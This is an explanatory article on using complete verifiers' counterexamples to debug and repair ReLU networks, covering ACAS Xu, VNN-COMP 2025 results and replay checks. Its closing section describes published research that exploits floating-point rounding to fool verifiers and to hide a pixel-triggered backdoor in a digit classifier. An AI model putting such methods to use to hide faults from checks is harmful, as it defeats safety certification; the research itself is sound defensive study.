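# Using verifier counterexamples to debug and repair neural networks

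## What a complete verifier returns when a network fails

Neural network verification automatically checks whether a trained network obeys a precisely stated rule on every input in some set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so it is impossible to run the network on each one. A verifier instead turns the network and the rule into a mathematical problem and solves it. A complete verifier returns a proof if the network obeys the rule, and otherwise returns a counterexample, which is a specific input on which the network breaks the rule.

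An engineer can run a counterexample through the network and watch the network fail, retrain on it, or use it to change the weights directly, none of which is possible with a proof. Exact verification is slow, though, and it is an open question whether the time it takes is justified mainly by its counterexamples or by its proofs.

### Networks, linear regions and properties

Most of the work concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called its bias, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise. The output layer usually has no ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases.

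Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their verifier with a network small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. At x = 0.8 the first unit is on, the second is off, and the output is 0.8. At x = −0.8 the units swap roles and the output is again 0.8, so the network computes the absolute value of x. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, which is true only when x is zero or more, the range that its example uses.)

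This toy network has two linear regions, which are sets of inputs on which every unit keeps the same on/off state. Within each region the network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Here that function is y = x for positive x and y = −x for negative x. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many of those patterns never occur, but the number helps explain why exact answers take so much computation.

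A property is a rule that the network must obey. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines it as a pair consisting of a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the property if every input in the set gives an allowed output. A counterexample is an input in the set whose output is not allowed. If the toy network must give outputs of at most 0.5 for inputs between 0 and 1, then x = 0.8 is a counterexample and x = 0.3 is not. x = 2 is not a counterexample either, although its output is far above 0.5, because the property doesn't cover inputs above 1.

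Some properties are safety rules that engineers write by hand for a particular application. Others require local robustness, which means that the network's classification of a given input must stay the same under any changes of at most some small amount δ to each coordinate. Image classifiers are usually checked for local robustness because nobody knows how to define a handwritten 7 in terms of pixels.

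### Three possible answers

A complete verifier searches for an input that violates the property. It returns "unsatisfiable" if no such input exists, which means the property holds, and "satisfiable" with a counterexample if it finds one. It may also time out without determining whether the property holds. Some tools can return "unknown", which in practice means the same as a timeout.

Timeouts are hard to avoid. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Of the other two answers, a counterexample is easier to check. Anyone can confirm it by running the network on it once and looking at the output, but there is no comparably short general check that no counterexample exists.

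In one robustness test, the verifier gave both answers for the same input. It found a misclassified neighbour within δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds, and took 609 seconds to prove that there was none within δ = 0.025.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A falsifier searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none, so finding none does not show that the network satisfies the property. Adversarial attacks that slightly alter an image until a classifier mislabels it are falsifiers for robustness properties.

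### The satisfaction function

Both sorts of tool often use a satisfaction function, which measures how well an output meets the property and is negative exactly when the output violates it. For the toy property, which allows outputs up to 0.5, a suitable choice is f(y) = 0.5 − y. At x = 0.3 the output is 0.3 and f is 0.2, so the property holds. At x = 0.8, f is −0.3, and at x = 1 it reaches −0.5, its lowest value in the input set.

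Verification then means minimizing f over the property's input set. The network satisfies the property if and only if the minimum is zero or more. When a property combines several conditions, *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) builds f by taking the minimum of the conditions' values where all of them must hold and the maximum where any one is enough.

A gradient-based falsifier starts at some input and moves it in the direction that lowers f until it can make no further progress. If the final value is negative, the falsifier has found a counterexample, but a positive value shows little, since f may be negative at another input.

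Complete verifiers differ in which counterexample they return. An optimal verifier finds the true minimum, which gives the most-violating counterexample, x = 1 in the toy case. An early-exit verifier stops at the first input it finds with a negative value, which might be x = 0.8 or x = 0.51. Boetius and colleagues note that early-exit verifiers are readily available, unlike optimal ones. Both kinds determine whether the property holds, but the choice may matter a good deal for a repair method that learns from the returned input.

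### ACAS Xu

Much of the literature on verification and repair uses ACAS Xu as a test bed. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft, called the ownship, how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is near. It was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, an awkward size for certified avionics hardware, so developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

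Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It produces five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3 degrees per second. The lowest score, not the highest, marks the best advisory. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

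Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and used their verifier to check each one on the networks it applies to, 171 queries in all.

| Property | Requirement | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
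| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: clear of conflict is not the best advisory | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: as in property 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
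| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Previous advisory weak right, intruder nearby: strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Properties 2 and 8 matter most for repair because they produced counterexamples. Property 2 covers encounters in which the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away (a little over ten miles) and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The clear-of-conflict advisory, meaning no turn is needed, may then fail to be the best advisory, but it must never be the worst. The satisfaction function is the largest of the other four scores minus the clear-of-conflict score. Implementers should use the formula from Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, because the version printed by Boetius and colleagues also includes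 the clear-of-conflict score in the maximum and so can never go negative.

Property 8 applies to only one network, the one for a previous advisory of weak left and 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation. Because the aircraft have plenty of time, the network should either keep advising weak left or stop alerting.

The verifier took about 39 minutes on average to find each counterexample to property 2 and about 11 hours to find the one to property 8. Each proof of property 1 took about 2 hours 40 minutes. These times are from a 2017 prototype, so they are a better guide to the relative difficulty of the queries than to how long later tools would take.

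Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that 34 networks violate at least one property. Of these, 33 violate property 2, one of which also violates property 8, and the remaining network violates property 7. The 2017 verifier ran out of time on that remaining network, so a timeout is not evidence of safety. The counts vary between papers. For property 2 alone, Boetius and colleagues report 34 violating networks, while the original study reports 35.

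### Repair and how to score it

Repair means changing a trained network so that it satisfies a property it used to violate, while keeping its other behaviour. Boetius and colleagues write this as an optimization problem: choose the weights that minimize some measure of lost performance, while keeping the satisfaction function at zero or above for every input the property covers. The measure might be the loss function from the original training, or how far the weights have moved. Without this measure, the problem would be trivial for many properties, because a network that always outputs the same harmless answer satisfies many safety rules.

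A point repair targets a finite list of inputs, while a region repair targets whole continuous sets of inputs. Either kind is provable if the method itself guarantees the result on the stated points or regions. Repairing a single counterexample is a point repair, so correcting the toy network at x = 0.8 guarantees nothing at x = 0.81, even though the property covers both.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) scores a repair with three measures. Efficacy is the share of targeted inputs that the repaired network gets right. It is 100% by construction for the paper's provable method. Generalization is the accuracy gained on inputs that resemble the targeted ones but were not used in the repair. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs unlike the targeted ones.

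Suppose a digit classifier fails on 100 foggy images and someone repairs it using those images. If it now reads all 100 correctly, efficacy is 100%. If its accuracy on other foggy images rises from 40% to 70%, generalization is 30 percentage points. If its accuracy on clear images falls from 97% to 95%, drawdown is 2 percentage points. Drawdown is negative if the repair improves accuracy on clear images.

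The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly and counted how often the repaired network agreed with the original one. High accuracy on this test means that the repaired network usually agrees with a network that has known faults. Away from the counterexamples, this agreement is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for correct behaviour.

### The claim and its rival

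The idea that counterexamples are the main practical benefit of exhaustive checking comes from model checking, a technique that Edmund Clarke and others developed from the early 1980s for hardware and software designs. A model checker examines every state that a design can reach. If the design can break a rule, the tool prints the sequence of steps that leads to the failure, and an engineer can follow it back to the fault. Boetius and colleagues cite a 2000 paper by Clarke and colleagues when they list model checking among the fields with counterexample-guided methods, a family that includes much of neural network repair.

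This argument partly applies to neural networks. A proof settles the question and leaves the engineer nothing further to do, whereas a counterexample is a reproducible failure that can go straight into a test suite or training set. Counterexamples also require less trust in the verifier. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee correct results. A false proof looks the same as a correct one, but an engineer can detect a false counterexample by running the network on it.

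Unlike a counterexample from software verification, a counterexample for a neural network doesn't lead back to the fault. For ACAS Xu, it is five input values, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues call certification tools "of no help in debugging unsafe DNNs" because the developer still has to keep altering the network and verifying it again until it passes. Their own repair method nonetheless uses counterexamples. To be worth defending, the claim that counterexamples help with debugging therefore has to cover every step from a failing input to a better network.

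The opposing view is that a counterexample is the same whichever tool finds it, and that testing and adversarial attacks find plenty with less computation. On this view, exact verification's only unique contribution is proof that no counterexamples remain. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered even that insufficient because a network can misbehave between the simulated cases.

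Their results on ACAS Xu give this view considerable support. Of the 171 queries, 130 ended in proofs and 36 in counterexamples. Thirty-five of the counterexamples concerned property 2, and the paper reports that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The remaining counterexample, for property 8, exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had already found this discrepancy, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

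Fast search can miss counterexamples that exist. When Boetius and colleagues tried a standard gradient attack on the ACAS Xu networks, it generally found no counterexamples, even though the networks had them. Relying on that attack alone would have made the networks look safe. A different falsifier, based on global optimization, ran about ten times faster than the verifier on the same networks.

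## What exact search finds that attacks miss

Most complete verifiers first run a fast falsifier, often a gradient attack, and begin the slower exact search only if the falsifier finds nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reproduces a description of NNV, a Vanderbilt University verifier that works this way. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If none violates the property, it computes bounds on the outputs, starting with a coarse method and finishing with an exact one.

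This order saves time, but it also means that many of the counterexamples a verifier returns come from the falsifier, and exact search finds only the ones the falsifier missed.

### How a gradient attack can miss

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), a falsifier that lowers the satisfaction function f in small gradient steps. If a step leaves the property's input set, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed input. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) recommends a random starting point and repeated restarts, which help in practice.

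The toy network that computes the absolute value of x shows why restarts matter. Suppose its output must be at most 0.5 for inputs between −0.6 and 0.4. The property fails for every x below −0.5. An attack that starts at x = 0.2 moves right, because the output grows in that direction, and stops at the edge of the input set, x = 0.4. The output there is 0.4 and f is 0.1, so the attack finds no counterexample. An attack that starts anywhere left of zero moves left and reaches the counterexample x = −0.6, where f is −0.1.

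In the toy case, 60% of starting points lead to a counterexample, so ten random starts would all miss only about once in 10,000 tries. In general, if the gradient leads to a violation from a share p of starting points, n independent restarts all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A thousand restarts all miss 37% of the time when p is one in a thousand, and 99% of the time when p is one in 100,000. The share p matters more than the share of the input set that violates the property, which is 10% in the toy case.

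### How branch-and-bound produces a counterexample

Branch-and-bound replaces luck with bookkeeping. It divides the problem into smaller ones, discards those that provably contain no violation, and keeps searching the rest. For a ReLU network, one round works like this:

1. Compute a lower bound on f over the whole input set. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds and the search is over.
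2. If the bound is negative, take the input that produced it as a candidate and run the real network on it. If f is negative there, the candidate is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, pick a unit that is on for some inputs and off for others. Make two subproblems, one that contains only the inputs for which the unit is on and one for which it is off.
4. Repeat the process on each subproblem, and drop any whose lower bound is zero or more.

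In the toy case, the crudest bound treats the two hidden units separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.4 and the second's between 0 and 0.6, so their sum is at most 1.0 and f is at least −0.5. This bound neither proves the property nor exposes a violation, because a sum of 1.0 would require x to be both 0.4 and −0.6. So the verifier splits on the first unit. When the unit is on, x lies between 0 and 0.4, the output equals x, and f is at least 0.1, so the verifier drops that half. When the unit is off, the output is −x and f can fall to −0.1 at x = −0.6. The verifier runs the network on −0.6 and gets 0.6, which confirms the counterexample.

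Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. Suppose a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The standard linear relaxation allows any output y that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These constraints define the smallest triangle containing the ReLU curve between l and u. Applied to the toy network, the relaxation gives an upper bound of −0.2x + 0.48 on the output, which peaks at 0.6 when x = −0.6. The first candidate is therefore a real counterexample, found without splitting.

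In larger networks, the relaxed problem usually reaches its minimum at a combination of unit values that no input produces, and the real network satisfies the property on the candidate input. Each split fixes the state of one unit, which removes some of the relaxation's error. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is affine on the remaining inputs, the bound is exact, and any negative minimum comes from a real counterexample. Splitting therefore makes the method complete, but it can also produce up to 2ⁿ subproblems for n undecided units.

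A unit is stable if it stays on, or stays off, over the whole input set. The toy network's two units are both stable on inputs from 0 to 1 and both undecided on inputs from −0.6 to 0.4. Stable units need no split, so the number of undecided units predicts the difficulty of a query much better than the size of the network does. One competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes queries harder by turning stable units into undecided ones without changing what the network computes.

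An early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample. To find the worst one, the search continues and drops only subproblems whose lower bound is at least the lowest value of f found so far, rather than all those whose bound is zero or more. Suppose an attack on the toy network has returned x = −0.55, where f is −0.05. The half with x above zero has a bound of 0.1, so the verifier drops it. The other half has a bound of −0.1, so it might contain a worse input. At the candidate x = −0.6, f equals that bound, which proves that no input is worse.

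Tools differ mainly in how they bound and what they split:

- α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, passes linear bounds through the layers on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer program, which represents each unit's state with a variable that must be 0 or 1 and leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver.
- NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, learns from dead ends. When a combination of unit states cannot contain a violation, it records the conflict so that it need not explore the same combination again.
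- PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input set itself on small problems and splits on units for larger networks.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) argues that branch and bound can work on any network for which someone can write a good bounding function, whereas mixed-integer encodings and Katz and colleagues' verifier are limited to ReLU networks. It also suggests tightening the relaxation by constraining groups of units together rather than one at a time. α,β-CROWN has since added branch and bound for general nonlinear functions and extra constraints that tighten its bounds.

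### What seven tools found in 2025

The annual VNN-COMP competition offers the broadest comparison. Each instance is one property to check on one network within a time limit. A tool earns ten points for either a proof or a counterexample, and for a counterexample it must supply the violating input so the organizers can replay it. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew.

The table below compares the winner, α,β-CROWN, with SobolBox, the only entrant that is purely a falsifier, on the 16 benchmarks of the regular track. SobolBox spreads sample points evenly over the input set and then improves the most extreme ones by local optimization.

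| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | No answer | Counterexamples by SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 43 |
| cersyve (control safety) | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 | not entered |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 400–800 | 62 | 39 | 23 | 0 | 15 |
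| CORA (images) | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 | not entered |
| Distribution shift (images) | 792 | 72 | 65 | 7 | 0 | not entered |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | about 4,000 | 150 | 131 | 19 | 0 | not entered |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 5,376 | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 | not entered |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
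| safeNLP (text) | 30 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 | 215 |
| SAT ReLU (synthetic) | 2–100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| SoundnessBench (synthetic) | about 12,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | not entered |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 | not entered |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 2 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| **Total** | | 2,699 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 124 | 317 |

The extended track contained nine more benchmarks with 749 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 491 of them, found counterexamples for 115, and left 143 unanswered. No tool found more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN on any of the 25 benchmarks.

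In the regular track, 42% of its answers were counterexamples, but this is weak evidence of how often networks fail in practice. The text benchmark safeNLP supplied 647 of the 1,082 counterexamples, and without it the share drops to 29%. The benchmarks' proposers also decided how many violations to include. Half of the SAT ReLU instances are violations by construction, and all of the SoundnessBench instances are violations. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed the instances that a simple method could prove and kept a minority with known adversarial examples to catch faulty verifiers.

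On the nine benchmarks that SobolBox entered, it found 317 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 803. Most of the difference comes from safeNLP and SAT ReLU. On the other seven, SobolBox found 92 of 106. A weak falsifier can therefore find most of the counterexamples on some problems and very few on others, and the number of inputs explains part of this. SobolBox found 43 of 47 on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and a third on safeNLP, which has thirty.

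SobolBox also reports that a property holds when it has found no violation. Its developer describes this as a high-confidence answer without a guarantee. On safeNLP, 403 of its answers were wrong under the scoring that allows for rounding error.

### Violations that only some tools found

The competition results list a runtime for each instance but not the stage that produced the answer, so runtimes are only indirect evidence of what exact search contributed. They are still informative on ACAS Xu, where the time limit was 116 seconds. The next table gives every tool's time in seconds on five violated instances that took NeuralSAT more than a minute. The bottom row gives each tool's start-up time, which the runtimes seem to include.

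| Instance | α,β-CROWN | nnenum | CORA | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SobolBox | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 | 96.1 | wrong | none |
| 49 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 17.7 | none | 114 | none | none |
| 50 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 12.1 | none |
| 182 | 6.4 | 32.7 | 13.7 | 31.6 | 94.6 | none | none |
| 183 | 6.4 | 1.2 | none | 16.6 | 87.6 | 2.9 | 17.0 |
| Start-up | 6.0 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 14.2 |

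NeuralSAT found most of its ACAS Xu counterexamples within about two seconds of starting up. The most likely explanation for the ones that took longer is that its quick first stage missed them and the exact search then found them. If so, exact search found at least a tenth of NeuralSAT's counterexamples on this benchmark.

But the verifier nnenum needed less than a second of actual work on four of the five instances, and α,β-CROWN took at most 0.6 seconds beyond start-up on all of them. That left little time for a deep search, so the difficulty came from some tools' first stages rather than from the instances themselves.

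Counterexample counts varied more across verifiers on MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each found 19, PyRAT 18, nnenum 12, CORA 9 and NNV 4. A complete verifier with a time limit can miss violations, just as an attack can.

### Where the gap is wide

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) examines image classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to ε per pixel. It uses mixed-integer programming to find the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel each image, called the minimum adversarial distortion. The paper could therefore identify which adversarial examples the PGD attack missed and how close those were to the ε limit.

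PGD was very successful when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε. At the same minimum distortion, PGD also succeeded more often against networks trained for a smaller ε than against those trained for a larger one, as long as that distortion was well below the smaller ε.

Attacks may miss violating inputs because these inputs can fill very little of the allowed region. Suppose there are only two pixels, the boundary between the classes is straight, and the nearest misclassified input requires 90% of the allowed change in both pixels. The violating inputs then fill one corner of the allowed square, about 0.5% of its area. With three pixels, they fill about 0.06% of the cube. With hundreds of pixels, random sampling has almost no chance of finding one. The gradient would still point to the corner if the boundary were straight,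 but a network's boundary bends, so the attack can end up elsewhere.

Tjeng and colleagues conclude from this pattern that someone could train a network so that as many images as possible have a minimum distortion just under ε. Such a network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable to changes of the permitted size. This could also happen unintentionally, because training against an attack rewards a network for defeating that attack, and one way to do so is to have violations that the attack rarely finds.

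Other results on networks trained against attacks support the same conclusion. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) combines PGD with the bound propagation that verifiers use, which adds information about a whole neighbourhood to the gradient at a single point. On three adversarially trained digit classifiers, the combined attack achieved an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD. The paper also compares the results from 100,000 random starting points and concludes that PGD is not the strongest gradient-based attack. So part of the gap between PGD and exact search exists because PGD is weak, and a better attack can close that part without proving anything.

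Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, also borrow from exact methods. Their attack optimizes directly over linear regions, where the network is affine and the best input is comparatively easy to compute, but unlike branch-and-bound, it doesn't account for every region. Because it doesn't follow gradients, it is less susceptible to defences that spoil them.

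The SAT ReLU benchmark is the extreme case of few violating inputs. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built each instance from a logical formula over up to 100 true-or-false variables. An input counts as a violation only if every coordinate is exactly 0 or 1 and the resulting assignment makes the formula true. The violating inputs are therefore isolated points, which a sampler has almost no chance of hitting. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples, while SobolBox found 10. Nobody deploys networks like these, so the benchmark shows that a large gap is possible but not how often one occurs.

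SoundnessBench was also designed for this purpose, with counterexamples planted in its specifications so that PGD would have trouble finding them. α,β-CROWN found all 50, NeuralSAT found 30, and CORA found none. NeuralSAT also wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA 18. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so that tool's perfect score is weaker evidence for exact search than it looks. The other two tools' false proofs are more informative because they show that a faulty verifier can miss a violation and also certify that none exists.

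Control networks with only a few inputs can defeat gradient attacks for a different reason. The gradient attack that Boetius and colleagues tried on ACAS Xu failed, probably because the properties cover large parts of the input space, so the slope at a starting point gives little information about a violation far away. SobolBox still found 43 of the 47 counterexamples, usually within a fraction of a second of starting up, because five dimensions are few enough to cover with samples. On ACAS Xu, exact search therefore has a much smaller advantage over falsifiers in general than over gradient attacks, so a developer with a small controller should try sampling before concluding that only a verifier will do.

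### Where exact search adds little

Two benchmarks come close to a direct test, because their designers used PGD to remove easy violations before the competition. In the first, ml4acopf, the networks predict the operation of electric power grids, and the designers adjusted each property until a simple PGD attack found no violation. α,β-CROWN still found counterexamples in 5 of the 69 instances, about 7%. SobolBox, a different kind of falsifier, found three of the five, so at most two needed more than a change of falsifier.

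The second benchmark, a set of small vision transformers (a type of image classifier) with about 70,000 parameters each, used a much stronger filter. It excluded every image for which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, as well as those that a simple method could already prove robust. Of the 200 remaining instances, α,β-CROWN proved 125 and left 75 unresolved. Neither it nor the other two entrants found a violation within 100 seconds, though some may exist among the unresolved instances.

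When violating inputs are plentiful, the initial attack finds one immediately and the exact stage can add only proofs. On the CORA benchmark of image classifiers, which includes both conventionally and robustly trained networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each found 131 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN typically returned a counterexample within half a second of starting up. On this benchmark, the exact stage added only 22 proofs.

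On the TLL benchmark of two-input networks, all seven tools found all 17 counterexamples, including NNV, which proved none of the 15 properties that held. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. One of its 18 instances was violated, and all four tools that entered found the violation. α,β-CROWN proved the other 17 instances, and NNV proved none of them.

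The VGG-16 result shows how far exact tools have come since Croce and Hein wrote in 2018 that mixed-integer methods "do not scale to large networks", but the network's size makes the problem look harder than it was. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most units stable. On CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where every pixel can change, α,β-CROWN answered 64.5% of the instances within 100 seconds. On vision transformers fifty times smaller, it answered 62.5%.

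When a property fails, NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of violating inputs instead of a single point, which no attack offers. Engineers can use that set to see how far the failure extends, which matters for any repair meant to cover a region. But this is the most computationally demanding analysis that NNV performs, and NNV answered fewer regular-track instances than any other tool.

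## Checking that a counterexample is real and worth fixing

A verifier analyses a mathematical model of the network, usually one that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed software rounds its results, runs on particular hardware and often rescales its inputs first, so a counterexample is only a candidate until that software fails on it too. Even a confirmed failure doesn't always need a repair, because the property may be wrong or the input may never occur in practice.

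### Replaying the input

A careful replay has four steps:

1. Store the input in the number format that the deployed network reads. A 32-bit floating-point number needs nine significant decimal digits to survive being written to a file and read back.
2. Check that the stored input still lies in the property's input set, with no allowance for rounding.
3. Run the deployed network on it, with its preprocessing, on the runtime and hardware that it will use.
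4. Compute the satisfaction function f from the output and check that it is negative.

Rounding a counterexample to inputs the system can receive can make the failure disappear. If a camera delivers 8-bit pixels, each pixel takes one of 256 values, and on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.5 isn't one of them. The nearest are 127/255, about 0.498, and 128/255, about 0.502. An engineer has to round every pixel of the counterexample to an available value and check whether the network still fails.

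Preprocessing causes a similar problem. The verifier usually analyzes only the network file, so if other code shrinks a photograph before the network runs, the counterexample is a shrunken image. The engineer still has to find a full-size photograph that shrinks to it.

Quantization converts a network's weights and sums to low-precision integers, which changes the function the network computes. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) cites earlier findings that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantized ones. Quantization may remove some of the original network's counterexamples and introduce new ones.

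### Violations smaller than the rounding error

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and a network rounds after almost every addition and multiplication. Solvers add more error by treating a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than a small tolerance, often around one millionth.

Suppose the property to verify is that the toy network computing the absolute value of x outputs at most 0.5 for inputs between 0 and 0.5. The property holds because the output equals the input in that range. A solver with a tolerance of one millionth may still return x = 0.5000008 as a counterexample, because it counts this input as inside the input set and the output exceeds the limit. The second step of the replay rejects this input.

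Rounding the output can also remove a violation. Property 1 of ACAS Xu limits the clear-of-conflict score to 1,500, and 32-bit floating-point numbers near that value are about 0.00012 apart. If the exact score were 1,500.00005, the nearest number the software could store would be 1,500, which is allowed.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but satisfied it on another.

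If a violation is this small, the engineer can start a gradient attack at the counterexample to try to lower f further. A much lower value makes the violation clear. If f stays near zero, the network is at the edge of what the property allows, and it makes sense to require a margin, such as f ≥ 0.001 instead of f ≥ 0. The margin also protects a later repair, since rounding the repaired weights can undo a narrow fix.

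### How a real violation escapes a verifier

A tiny rounding error can make branch-and-bound discard a subproblem too early. Suppose the correct lower bound on f is −0.0000003 and rounding raises it to 0.0000002. The verifier then discards a subproblem that may contain a counterexample, and may report a proof.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks in which rounding error makes the verifier's answer completely wrong. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷, so the order of a sum matters: 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0. One unit in their network computes such a sum, and the result determines the class. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. The verifier, the mixed-integer tool MIPVerify from Tjeng and colleagues, uses a general-purpose solver that may add the terms in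 a different order and lose the 1.

One experiment tried 500 values of one weight with 17 sizes of a large weight, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, and ran MIPVerify with three different solvers. Every network had a counterexample, but MIPVerify always reported that there was none.

Weights that large are easy to spot, so the researchers spread each one over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, weights averaging about 6.5 multiply to 2⁵⁴. MIPVerify gave wrong results for the disguised networks in every test where the product was above 2⁵⁴, and in 92% to 99% of tests where it was 2⁵⁴. The same method can hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. The backdoor switches on when the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every image of the standard data set, so ordinary testing would not trigger it. Adding tiny perturbations to the weights defeats this attack, though the researchers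 expect other numerical attacks exist.

These networks are malicious by design. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, left the network alone and looked for inputs on which MIPVerify's proofs fail. Their search had three steps:

1. Dim a test image until the verifier is just able to prove it robust, so that dimming it by a further ten-millionth or less would change the verdict.
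2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the dimmed image closest to misclassification.
3. Run the real software on that changed image, and keep adding random noise of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel until rounding tips the classification over.

They tested 32 images from each of two data sets on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a machine learning library. In 82 of these 320 cases, they found a misclassified image although the verifier had reported that none existed. They found one in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, compared with 8 of the 64 that used matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. In 18 cases, the image from the second step was already misclassified before they added any noise.

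The starting images were artificial, because the method dims each image until the proof barely holds. Proofs with a comfortable margin would be harder to break. The paper's own check supports this, since CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose looser bounds leave some slack, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the dimmed ones. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes an attack that also works on unaltered test images, within the radius that the certificate covers.

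Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 gives no guarantee, because the numerical error can be much larger for some networks. In their tests, one attack succeeded on an image that the real software had initially classified correctly by a margin of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, several hundred times a typical solver tolerance. They also built a network that fooled CROWN on all five implementations.

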